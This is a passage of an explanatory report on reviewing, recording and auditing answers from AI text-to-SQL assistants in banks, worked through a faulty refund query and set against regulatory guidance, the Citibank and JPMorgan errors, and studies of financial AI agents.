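The account assistant is a fairly good argument for guidance that depends on how a tool is used. A strict rule for every AI tool that reads customer records would make a banker wait for a formal review before mentioning a regional trend to a client, while a lenient rule for every internal tool would let the refund list through without one. The OCC argues in its April bulletin that a practice suited to one bank may be ineffective at another with different risks. The OCC (2026) also presented the same guidance, in a news release, as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

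American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance leaves banks to work out too much for themselves about AI, especially agents. The November framework addressed part of this complaint by covering the systems that the agencies had left out. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, but Greenberg Traurig advises them to pay close attention to it because their examiners will have read it. Two examiners could reasonably place the same assistant in different tiers, and neither tier would come with a ready-made set of controls for the bank to adopt.

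Binding rules do not settle how much checking is enough. Article 14 requires effective oversight without fixing the share of wrong answers a reviewer has to catch, and FINRA's rule sets a standard of reasonableness. A legally required catch rate might not help much, because a rate that is adequate for a client visit could be far too low for refunds. Regulators could usefully add worked cases, including some as ordinary as a regional total, with the checks they would consider sufficient.

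Until regulators issue guidance on generative AI, banks have to judge each use by its consequences. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the basic principles of knowing the risk, where the output goes and who is accountable still apply. With a chat tool, the hardest of these to know is where the output goes. An employee can copy a list of accounts from the chat window into a payment file, and the system may have no record of why she wanted it.

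## Review and sign-off before a firm acts

How much checking an answer needs depends on what the firm is about to do with it. Suppose the relationship manager asks how much customers paid in March in a monthly account fee, and the assistant answers 244,000. The correct figure is 240,000, because 12,000 accounts paid 20 each. The assistant ran this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(monthly_fees.amount)
FROM monthly_fees
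JOIN accounts ON accounts.account_id = monthly_fees.account_id
JOIN holders ON holders.account_id = monthly_fees.account_id
WHERE charged_on >= '2026-03-01'
  AND charged_on < '2026-04-01'
  AND closed_on IS NULL;
```

The query has two faults. The join to `holders` counts the fee twice for 900 joint accounts, which adds 18,000 to the total. The last line keeps only accounts open today, so it drops 700 accounts that paid the fee and have since closed, which removes 14,000. Together they make the total 1.7% too high.

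### Three uses of one answer

If the relationship manager tells a meeting of branch managers that the fee brings in about a quarter of a million a month, the error does no harm. In a management report on fee income, the error probably won't change any decision, but the report won't match the bank's accounts. If the bank decides it should never have charged the fee, and someone turns the rows behind the same answer into a refund list, the bank will pay 900 accounts 40 instead of 20 and pay 700 others nothing.

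A bank could grade the three uses like this:

| Use | Who reviews | What they must see | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background for a meeting | The employee | The question as the system interpreted it, the period, and whether the bank has approved the query | Nobody |
| Figure in a management report | The employee and a data specialist | The approved definition, the query, and a control total | The manager responsible for the report |
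| List of accounts to charge or refund | The employee, a data specialist, and a second specialist who computes the list independently | All of the above, the full list, a sample traced to source records, and the differences between the two computations | The data specialist for the query, then the executive responsible for the accounts |

These recommended grades rise with the consequences of an error, as the OCC's tiers do, but a bank can apply them to each answer. The same answer of 244,000 moves up a grade and needs another review when someone finds a new use for it. Employees may not notice that they have changed the use, so a bank could assign any export of account numbers the highest grade until a reviewer decides otherwise.

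When reviewing a list of customers to charge, the reviewer should concentrate on the accounts listed, because a customer included by mistake loses money. Missing accounts are the greater worry when the list is for refunds.

### Restating the refund in plain words

The review of the refund list starts with the question and the approved definition. Here the bank has decided to pay one refund of 20 for each account that paid the fee in March, whether or not the account is still open. The data specialist then describes in plain words what the query does, and puts that next to the definition:

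| | The query | The definition |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Each holder of an account that paid the fee | Each account that paid the fee |
| Dates | Fees charged from 1 to 31 March | The same |
| Currency | One currency, no conversion | The same |
| Account status | Open today | Open or closed |

Someone who can't read SQL can now see both faults. The relationship manager knows the bank still owes money to people who have left, so she can object to "open today".

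The doubled accounts are easier to miss, because the specialist will notice them only if she writes down what one row represents. A description such as "fees matched with account holders" would also be true of this query, so she would have no reason to question it.

### Comparing counts as well as amounts

The next step is a comparison with a control total. The finance department's ledger records the March fees from the billing run, so it doesn't depend on the assistant's query:

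| | Refund list | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 244,000 | 240,000 |
| Rows in the list, or fees in the ledger | 12,200 | 12,000 |
| Different accounts | 11,300 | 12,000 |

A reviewer who looks only at the amounts sees a difference of 4,000, which she could easily blame on a few late corrections. A total can also match by accident, as happened earlier with the wrong status code, so she should compare the counts too. The list has 12,200 rows but only 11,300 different accounts, so 900 rows are repeats. The ledger has 12,000 accounts, so 700 are missing from the list.

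Removing the repeated rows lowers the list's total to 226,000, which is 14,000 below the ledger. This first repair makes the total look worse, so a reviewer in a hurry might undo it, even though the list is now closer to correct.

The ledger provides an exact control only because the bank owes a refund to everyone who paid. If the bank owed refunds only to students, for example because it had promised them free accounts, the ledger might not hold a separate total for them. The 240,000 would then be an upper limit, and reviewers would have to rely more on tracing accounts and on a second computation.

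### Tracing accounts, including those left out

To trace an account, the reviewer looks it up in the source records, such as its March statement, and confirms that it paid the fee and that the refund is right. She should also search the whole refund list for that account number, because each of the two rows for a joint account looks correct by itself and she could trace one without finding the other.

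No sample from the list can reveal an omitted account, so the reviewer needs another sample from somewhere else. If she draws n accounts at random from a group in which a share s is wrongly missing from the list, her chance of drawing at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

The choice of group makes a great difference. Suppose the bank has 600,000 accounts and she draws 50:

| Where she draws the 50 accounts | Share missing from the list in error | Chance of drawing at least one |
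|---|---|---|
| The refund list | 0% | 0% |
| All accounts not on the list | 0.12% | 6% |
| All accounts that paid the fee | 5.8% | 95% |

Most accounts that are not on the list never paid the fee, so she would learn very little by checking them. Sampling from the accounts that paid it is much better, but it still won't reliably find a rare omission. If the query had missed seven accounts instead of 700, a sample of 50 would have about a 3% chance of including one of them.

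She can do better by choosing some accounts deliberately. One closed account that paid the fee is enough to expose this fault, because the query drops all closed accounts. It also helps to include accounts that have two holders, a fee on the last day of the month, or an earlier refund. The test ledgers that Zhu and colleagues built around a definition's rules give this approach some support.

### A second computation

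For the highest grade, a second specialist produces the list again. She receives the question and the approved definition but doesn't see the first query or its result. If possible, she also starts from different data, such as the billing system's own file instead of the reporting tables. Her query could be quite short:

```sql
SELECT account_id, SUM(amount) AS refund
FROM billing_file
WHERE charged_on >= '2026-03-01'
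  AND charged_on < '2026-04-01'
GROUP BY account_id;
```

It returns 12,000 accounts with 20 each. Software then adds up the refunds for each account in the first list and compares the two lists account by account, in both directions:

- No account is only on the first list.
- 700 accounts are only on the second list.
- 900 accounts are on both, with 40 on the first and 20 on the second.

The specialists have to find the reason for each difference before anyone changes a query. If the second specialist adjusts her work until it matches the first list, the bank no longer has an independent check.

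Two people working separately can still make the same mistake, as four participants did in the search for authors named Adam. Suppose each wrote SQL by hand with the 64% accuracy that Ipeirotis and Zheng measured, and their errors were unrelated. Both would be right only 41% of the time, and the bank would have many disagreements to resolve. Specialists who know the bank's data should do better, but nobody should assume that a hand-written query is correct.

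A faulty definition affects both lists. If the bank's definition had covered only open accounts, both specialists could have followed it perfectly and agreed on 11,300 refunds.

For this refund, the steps would have found the two faults as follows:

| Step | 900 doubled joint accounts | 700 omitted closed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-language restatement | Finds them if it describes what one row represents | Finds them |
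| Comparison of amounts | Shows a difference but not its cause | The doubled refunds hide them |
| Comparison of counts | Finds them | Finds them |
| Tracing 50 rows from the list | Finds them only if the reviewer searches for repeats | Misses them |
| Tracing 50 accounts that paid | Likely to find them if the reviewer searches for repeats | 95% chance of finding them |
| Independent computation | Finds them unless the second query repeats the join | Finds them unless the second query also drops closed accounts |

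Comparing the counts takes a few minutes and finds both faults, so it should come early. It wouldn't detect a list with the right number of accounts but some wrong ones, so the slower steps are still worth doing for a refund.

### What the employee and the specialist each judge

The relationship manager can judge whether the bank is answering the right question. She knows why it is paying the refund, which customers complained, and roughly how many accounts had the fee. She may also know things the tables don't show, such as that one branch had already returned the fee in cash. The data specialist checks the joins, filters, codes and missing values, and whether the tables were complete when the query ran. He should also try the query on a few invented accounts, including a joint one and a closed one.

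The specialist and the relationship manager can't replace each other as reviewers. The specialist might approve a correctly written query for the wrong fee, and the relationship manager might approve the right fee without knowing that the query paid some accounts twice.

Each should therefore sign a statement about the part they checked. She confirms that the definition covers the customers the bank means to repay, and he confirms that the query follows that definition. The executive then accepts responsibility for paying a particular list. Before the bank pays, someone also has to confirm that the payment system holds 12,000 payments worth 240,000, because transferring a correct list to another program can still introduce errors.

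Reviewers may be under pressure to approve. Flanagan and colleagues warn of "action bias", in which experts, knowingly or not, score an AI system's output too high to get the system approved sooner. They recommend blinded review and rotating reviewers. Their warning is about tests of models, but a specialist whose manager wants the refunds out by Friday has a similar reason to approve too readily. A small credit union with one data specialist can't rotate reviewers, but it might ask its finance department or an outside accountant to do the second computation.

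### Three approvals of the same mistake

When two people review the same screen, the second has no more information than the first. If the screen shows 244,000 and both believe that the assistant counts each account once, both will approve it. They may also check less carefully, since each can assume that the other has checked.

Citibank's mistaken payment to the lenders of Revlon, the cosmetics company, shows how this can happen with three people. In August 2020, the bank had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest, according to Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Its program, Flexcube, calculated the interest owed to each lender and sent the payments. The payment was part of a larger deal that changed Revlon's loans. In Flexcube, the staff entered the transaction as if Revlon were repaying a whole loan, then set the program to send the principal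 (the amount borrowed) to an internal bank account.

According to the trial court's opinion, one person entered the payment, a second checked it, and a third, a Citibank manager, gave final approval. Diverting the principal required changes to three fields, but all three people believed that one was enough, and they approved a payment with only that field set. Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

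Flexcube sent the lenders nearly $900 million. vLex's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* quotes the appeals court calling the payment an "unwitting transfer" of the full outstanding principal.

All three had the authority to stop the payment, and the bank had followed its procedure. A fourth person with the same belief about the fields would probably have approved it too. The bank knew it meant to pay $7.8 million, and the amount about to leave was more than a hundred times that. Comparing the two figures could have caught the mistake, and it wouldn't have required any knowledge of Flexcube's fields.

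Getting the money back was slow. Some lenders returned their share, but a federal district court allowed others to keep about $500 million because Revlon owed them the money. An appeals court overturned that decision in 2022. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020) records in its later coverage that Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders by December 2022. A bank that overpays 900 customers by 20 each has a much smaller problem, but reclaiming the money may well cost more than the 18,000 it overpaid and annoy people it was trying to compensate.

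### A formula inside an approved method

JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The bank announced in its *Form 8-K* (2013) that a management task force had published its report on the losses and that a board committee agreed with its substance. The losses were partly blamed on a spreadsheet, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). An error in one formula had lowered the office's value at risk, an estimate of the most it would expect to lose on all but its worst days.

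The spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous website's account of the report, explains. Suppose that a rate rises from 100 to 110. The change relative to the average is:

(110 − 100) / 105 = 9.5%

The spreadsheet's version gives:

(110 − 100) / 210 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every such change. Prices appeared to move half as much as they did, which made the office's positions look less risky.

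JPMorgan had formally approved the new model. Forensic Legibility describes a review of whether the method was defensible, which would not show whether the spreadsheet implemented it correctly. A bank makes the same mistake if it approves the definition of a refund and assumes that the query follows it. Someone with a calculator and one pair of rates could have found the error, but only by working from the intended method rather than the spreadsheet. Comparing the result with the old model's might not have helped, because people expect a new model to give a different figure.

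The office had also proposed the change, although the value-at-risk figure was meant to limit its own trading. People later disputed whether the error was deliberate. An ordinary refund carries a comparable risk if the department whose budget pays for the refunds also chooses the definition and checks the list. That department saves money on every account the query leaves out, so someone else should at least do the second computation.

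The report attributed only part of what happened to the spreadsheet, which did not make the losing trades. The board's remedies went well beyond formula checks to include more systematic reports to directors on how the bank approves its models, and more staff with risk expertise in internal audit.

### Which steps researchers have tested

Much of this procedure rests on ordinary accounting practice and common sense. Experiments support a few parts of it:

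| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grading by consequence | Recommendation, similar to the OCC's approach |
| Plain-language restatement | Partly tested. Students repaired many queries with SQLucid's explanations but still accepted some wrong ones |
| Trying the query on invented accounts | Tested by Zhu and colleagues on queries written by models |
| Control total | Recommendation. The Basel Committee asks banks to reconcile risk data with its sources |
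| Tracing a sample | Recommendation. The chances given above are arithmetic and assume a random draw |
| Independent computation | Recommendation. Ipeirotis and Zheng measured how often people write correct SQL, but did not test pairs |
| Separate signatures | Recommendation. The Citibank and JPMorgan cases show how approval can fail, but not how often |

None of these experiments tested the whole procedure in a bank, so they don't show what share of faulty refund lists it would stop. A bank could find out by planting known errors in practice lists and counting how many its reviewers find.

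### Whether review cancels the time saved

Text-to-SQL is attractive because it is fast, so a long review could make it pointless. Flanagan and colleagues argue that if a firm tells its employees the model may be wrong, they have to review every output, and it becomes doubtful that the tool improves on the old process. A single wrong answer could lead an employee to verify all later ones by hand, which would eliminate the efficiency gain. They base this argument on experience at BNY and don't measure how long review takes.

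Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded 418 seconds per question with the text-to-SQL product and 629 by hand, a saving of about three and a half minutes. As a rough estimate, the product saves no labour overall if further review takes longer than that. If a second person also writes the query by hand, the total rises to 1,047 seconds, 66% more than one person working by hand.

For the highest grade, the objection is largely right if the bank would otherwise have trusted a single analyst. But at 64% accuracy, one analyst is not a safe standard for a refund. Two people working by hand would need 1,258 seconds, and using the product for one of the two computations saves about 17% of that time. The experiment was small, so these figures are only a guide.

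Staff at Corning Credit Union often used to wait two to three weeks, so a review that takes a day would still leave them much better off, even if it used as much labour as before.

Grading also keeps the total cost down, because few answers lead directly to a charge or refund. With assumed numbers for one month:

| Use | Answers | Review time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background for a meeting | 900 | 1 minute | 15 hours |
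| Figure in a management report | 90 | 20 minutes | 30 hours |
| List of accounts to charge or refund | 10 | 12 hours | 120 hours |
| All uses | 1,000 | | 165 hours |

Giving all 1,000 answers the full twelve hours each would take 12,000 hours. The ten lists account for most of the time under grading, and the bank will probably save little or no labour on them.

Approving a query for reuse spreads the specialist's time over many answers. If the specialist spends two hours testing a query and employees use it 100 times, the testing time is just over a minute per use. Someone still has to check the parameters, the data and the purpose every time, but nobody has to read the SQL again until the definition or the tables change.

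Another way to save time is to have experts check only a sample of answers. Flanagan and colleagues consider it highly probable that limited expert time will force firms to do this, and that a small sample will miss rare but critical failures. They suggest combining automatic checks with occasional close review by experts. That seems reasonable for background answers, but it is a poor substitute for reviewing each refund list, since an unreviewed list could leave out 700 customers.

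A firm can also save time by making review a formality. The BNY paper mentions lawsuits alleging that the health insurers UnitedHealth and Cigna used AI to deny medical claims without proper human review, in some cases spending as little as 1.2 seconds per claim. Nobody could restate a question or trace an account in that time.

To decide whether a review is worth its cost, a bank can compare the cost with the harm it is likely to prevent. The review pays for itself if:

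e × c × L > K

Here e is the error rate and c is the reviewer's catch rate, as before; L is the average loss from acting on a wrong answer, and K is the cost of the review. Suppose 30% of answers are wrong, the reviewer catches half of them, and twenty minutes of her time cost 20. The review is then worthwhile if a wrong answer costs the bank more than about 133 on average. A slightly wrong remark in a meeting will rarely cost that much. With the faulty refund list, the bank would have overpaid some customers by 18,000 and underpaid others by 14,000, not counting the cost of complaints.

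## Records and later audit of AI answers

In April 2026, the assistant told the relationship manager that customers had paid 244,000 in monthly account fees in March. Suppose an internal auditor asks a year later where the figure came from. The bank has kept only the chat transcript, which contains the manager's question, the answer and the time. The transcript doesn't show that the query counted 900 joint accounts twice and left out 700 closed ones.

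If someone also saved the query, the auditor can run it again on today's tables. But its last line keeps only accounts that are open when it runs. Another 600 accounts have closed since then, 50 of them joint, so the query returns 650 fewer rows of 20 each:

244,000 − (650 × 20) = 231,000

The auditor now has two figures, and the ledger has a third, 240,000. He can't tell how much of the difference comes from the query and how much from a year of changes in the data. Asking the assistant the same question again wouldn't help, because the model may write a different query.

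### What to keep

To reproduce the answer and judge the review, the auditor needs eight things:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The question, with any earlier ones it depends on | "And in March?" means little without the question before it |
| The query and its parameter values | They show which rows and columns produced the figure |
| The data as they stood | Only these let him rerun the query and get 244,000 |
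| The approved definition and its version | The bank may have changed the definition since |
| The model, its version, instructions and settings | They help him find other answers with the same fault |
| The raw result | It shows whether the error arose in the database or in the model's sentence |
| The wording the employee saw | It shows what she relied on, including any warning |
| The reviewer's evidence and decision | They show what she checked and for which use |

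Most of these items appear in COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from a private US body sponsored by five accounting and audit associations. For high-impact uses, it recommends logging prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions and settings. It also recommends that firms match the amount of documentation to the importance of the use, aiming for "traceability, not paperwork". A bank could keep all eight items for a refund list and much less for a remark in a meeting.

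The data are usually the hardest item to keep. A bank can save a copy of the rows that the query read, which is easy for 12,000 fees but expensive for a billion transactions. It can also keep a history of every change, with the date the change took effect and the date the bank recorded it. Suppose a customer closed an account on 28 March but a branch entered the closure on 20 April. A query run on 10 April treated the account as open, so the auditor has to reconstruct the tables as they stood on 10 April, without the closure entered later.

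### Right number, wrong account

Researchers who test AI agents on company filings also have to trace figures to their sources. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) put 540 questions to three agents, which searched the filings and wrote short reports. One question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but the group held 2,854,645. The number 256 appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group.

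NumTrace checks each number in three ways:

- **Value:** Do the digits and the arithmetic match the source?
- **Binding:** Does the number belong to the company, measure, period, unit and scope that the report gives for it?
- **Support:** Does a current, authoritative filing back both the number and its meaning?

The 256 passes the first check and fails the other two. The researchers call a number that passes on value but fails on binding "right number, wrong account":

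| Agent | Numbers scored | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Right number, wrong account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

The agents did worst on group totals, where fewer than half of their numbers passed the binding check. A bank's assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it reported one branch's deposits as the region's. An auditor who traced that figure to the branch's ledger would find that it matched, so tracing alone would not reveal the error.

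The researchers worked from a frozen copy of 2,163 documents because companies can amend their filings. They identified the copy by a hash, a short code that a program computes from the contents. If anyone alters the copy, the code no longer matches. A bank could also use a hash to detect changes to its saved data, but it couldn't use the hash to recover data it hadn't saved.

The scores depend heavily on the program that marks the answers. Fixing bugs in it raised Claude's binding score on the same answers from 70.8% to 93.8%. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 of the numbers. The analyst's verdicts suggest that about 20% of the remaining binding failures were false alarms and about 5% of the passes were wrong. Some errors arose because the search step missed the right passages. Each agent answered only once, and the researchers couldn't fully record the models' settings because two of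 the agents ran through tools that hide the settings for randomness.

### An accepted answer is not an audit opinion

In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts an answer, rejects it or abstains. They began with 190 wrong answers from financial agents and had a language model sort them by cause. In 145 cases, the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the answer. Only two cases were errors in arithmetic or in basic accounting relationships, so rerunning the agents' calculations would have exposed very few of the mistakes.

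FinVerify uses a language model to pick out the numbers behind an answer and quote a passage for each. Ordinary code discards any quote that doesn't appear in the source. Fixed rules then apply up to five checks:

1. The source was public by the date in question.
2. It supports the number.
3. The numbers share the same period, unit and basis.
4. The calculation is right.
5. The formula suits the question.

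The system accepts an answer only if every applicable check passes. It rejects the answer if a check proves an error, and abstains if it lacks the evidence to decide.

One question was about the current assets of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, in millions of dollars. The AI answered 8,946, the sum of four figures from the filing. But the company's own formula includes a fifth item, inventory of 4,804, which brings the total to 13,750. An auditor who checked only the addition would have passed the answer, but FinVerify compared it with the formula and rejected it.

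The researchers tested FinVerify on five sets of answers:

| Test set | Answers | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct but rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 485 | 1 | 17 | 4 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67 | 33 | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| FinQA | 600 | 446 | 49 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA | 600 | 544 | 43 | 13 | 39 |
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 357 | 90 | 21 | 65 | 67 |

FinVerify did best on XBRLFiling, where it could read figures that companies had labelled in a standard format and the formulas that connect them. On FinQA and TAT-QA, it had only a passage and a table. On the last set, which consists of long agent reports, 23% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A language model judge did worse on that set, accepting 120 wrong reports, but it didn't have the filing tables that FinVerify used. The 190 wrong answers that shaped the five checks come from this set, so FinVerify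 may do worse on new reports.

Guan and colleagues warn that "an accepted claim is not an audit opinion". An audit opinion is an auditor's formal conclusion about a company's financial statements, and the auditor takes responsibility for it. When FinVerify accepts a claim, it means only that certain checks found support for that one answer. The researchers intend FinVerify as an aid to human review.

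NumTrace worked on filings and related company documents, and FinVerify on filings, short passages with tables, and agents' reports. Neither team tested its system on a database of customer accounts, so the results don't show how often such checks would catch a double-counted joint account. The FinVerify team did apply new checks to its stored records without calling the language model again. A bank that discovers a faulty join could search a year of saved queries for it in the same way.

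### What an outside auditor has to test

If a public company uses an AI-generated total in its accounts, the company's outside auditor may need to test that total. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets binding standards for these auditors in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, requires an auditor who uses information from the company to test the information's accuracy and completeness, or to test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. The refund list from the fee query would fail on accuracy because of the 900 doubled accounts and on completeness because of the 700 missing ones.

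Testing the controls works well for a fixed monthly report because, if the auditor has tested the program and the bank controls changes to it, next month's report will use the same logic. When the AI generates a new query for each question, testing one answer gives only weak evidence about the next, so an approved query is much easier to audit.

The standard separates recalculation, which checks the arithmetic, from reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that the company's staff performed. Multiplying 12,200 rows by 20 confirms the 244,000, but repeating the reviewer's comparison of accounts with the ledger would show that the list is wrong. The auditor can't rely on interviews alone to conclude that a control works, so a reviewer's assurance that she always checks the joins is not enough.

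Recent amendments to this standard and a related one apply to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. They cover "technology-assisted analysis", in which auditors use software to analyse electronic data. According to the PCAOB, the amendments are meant to reduce the risk that auditors who use such analysis will issue a report without enough evidence.

One new paragraph concerns electronic data that a company received from outside, such as a file of card payments. The auditor must understand where the data came from and how the company handled it, and then test either whether the company changed the data or the company's controls over it. In a September 2025 policy statement, the PCAOB described circumstances in which it won't treat the absence of separate testing as a violation.

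None of this settles how to audit a query that a model wrote. According to CalCPA, California's society of accountants, AI tools in auditing still fall largely under older standards. The PCAOB asked for comments in 2026 on how to update those standards.

### Management's own duty

US law requires a public company's own management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. That term covers the checks that keep material errors out of the accounts, such as a monthly comparison of fee income with the ledger. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) reminds auditors that if such a check uses a report from a computer system, the check's effectiveness depends partly on the controls over the report's accuracy and completeness.

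An AI answer can become part of a control without anyone planning it. Under COSO's definition, "reliance" begins when management uses AI output as part of its evidence that a control works. Suppose a bank's AI assistant matches fees to ledger entries, and a manager approves the result after looking only at the assistant's output. She is relying on the AI, so COSO expects the bank to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain its sampling, and keep evidence of how it resolved exceptions. If an analyst repeats the matching on all the entries or a sample and records his review, the bank isn't relying on the AI in this sense and may need less evidence about it.

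COSO's guidance isn't law, but the distinction is useful, because it depends on what the manager actually did.

### Rules on keeping prompts and outputs

Whether a firm must keep its prompts and outputs is partly unsettled. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests that brokers log them and track which model version they used. It gives much more detail on such monitoring than the 2025 report, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Some commentators have read the 2026 report as creating a new record-keeping duty. The vendor Archive Intel disagrees because FINRA lists the logs among practices a firm "may want to consider".

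SEC rules that require brokers to keep communications about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years may apply to AI answers. A client letter that contains an AI-generated figure is clearly covered. It is less clear whether a question typed into an internal tool is covered, or whether a broker that must keep a record must also keep the query behind a figure in it. A broker should get legal advice on these points before it lets a chat tool delete its history.

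In the European Union, the AI Act will require firms that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Financial firms will have to keep these logs with the other documents that financial law requires. An assistant that only totals balances is probably not high-risk. Six months would also be too short for an audit a year later. Data protection law forbids firms to keep personal data longer than they need it. The bank should decide in advance how long to keep each kind of record, and restrict access to copies that contain customers' details.

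### What 299 clean answers prove

With good records, the auditor can check a random sample of the year's answers. If 299 randomly chosen answers contain no errors, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, because at a 1% error rate the chance of finding none would be just under 5% (0.99²⁹⁹). If one of the 299 is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 1.6%.

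This assumes that he recognises every error in the sample. If he would miss half of them, the same clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 2%.

The sample also gives every answer equal weight, regardless of how much money is involved. The monthly volumes assumed earlier come to 12,000 answers a year, including 120 lists of accounts to charge or refund. An error rate below 1% means fewer than 120 wrong answers, but 119 of them could be lists. If each list pays out 240,000, the faulty lists would cover more than 28 million. Each list has only a 2.5% chance of being sampled.

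### Sampling by value

To estimate how much money went out in wrong payments, the auditor can use monetary unit sampling. The payments on the 120 lists total 28.8 million. He picks 299 single units of currency at random from that total, finds the payment that each one belongs to, and checks that payment. A payment of 2,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to come up as a payment of 20. If all the payments he checks are correct, he can conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the money, or 288,000, went out in wrong payments.

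This method works well on the doubled refunds. If the bank had paid the faulty list, 36,000 of the 244,000 would have gone to accounts that received 40 instead of 20. That is about 15% of the money, so 20 draws from this list would have a 96% chance of including at least one of those payments.

This sample, like any drawn from the list, can't include the 700 omitted accounts, so the auditor also has to sample the fees that customers paid. Similarly, under the PCAOB's standard, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a test is designed to detect amounts that are too high or too low.

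An auditor may also check every payment above a certain amount. That covers a large share of the money, but under the same standard he can't project the result to the smaller payments.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

A sample of approved answers shows how many errors got through, but not how many the reviewers caught. To measure that, the bank can have someone outside the review team mix answers with known errors, for example 50 of them, into the normal work. If the reviewers reject 30, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%.

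The bank can then estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose that they also rejected 90 answers that turned out to contain real errors:

Estimated real errors = 90 / 0.60 = 150

About 60 errors would have got past them, though the number could be from about 34 to 105, based on the ends of the interval for the catch rate.

The estimate holds only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. In Venkat and Anjali's audit of a confidence score, the score caught most planted errors but fewer than half of the real ones. A bank should therefore plant mistakes that its reviewers have missed before, such as a joint account counted twice or a closed account left out, rather than invented tables and absurd totals. It should also mix in correct answers that look odd, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

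Reviewers should know that such tests take place but not which answers they include. According to the PCAOB's standard, people may work differently when someone is watching. The bank also needs a reliable way to stop a planted refund list before it reaches the payment system, even if every reviewer approves it.
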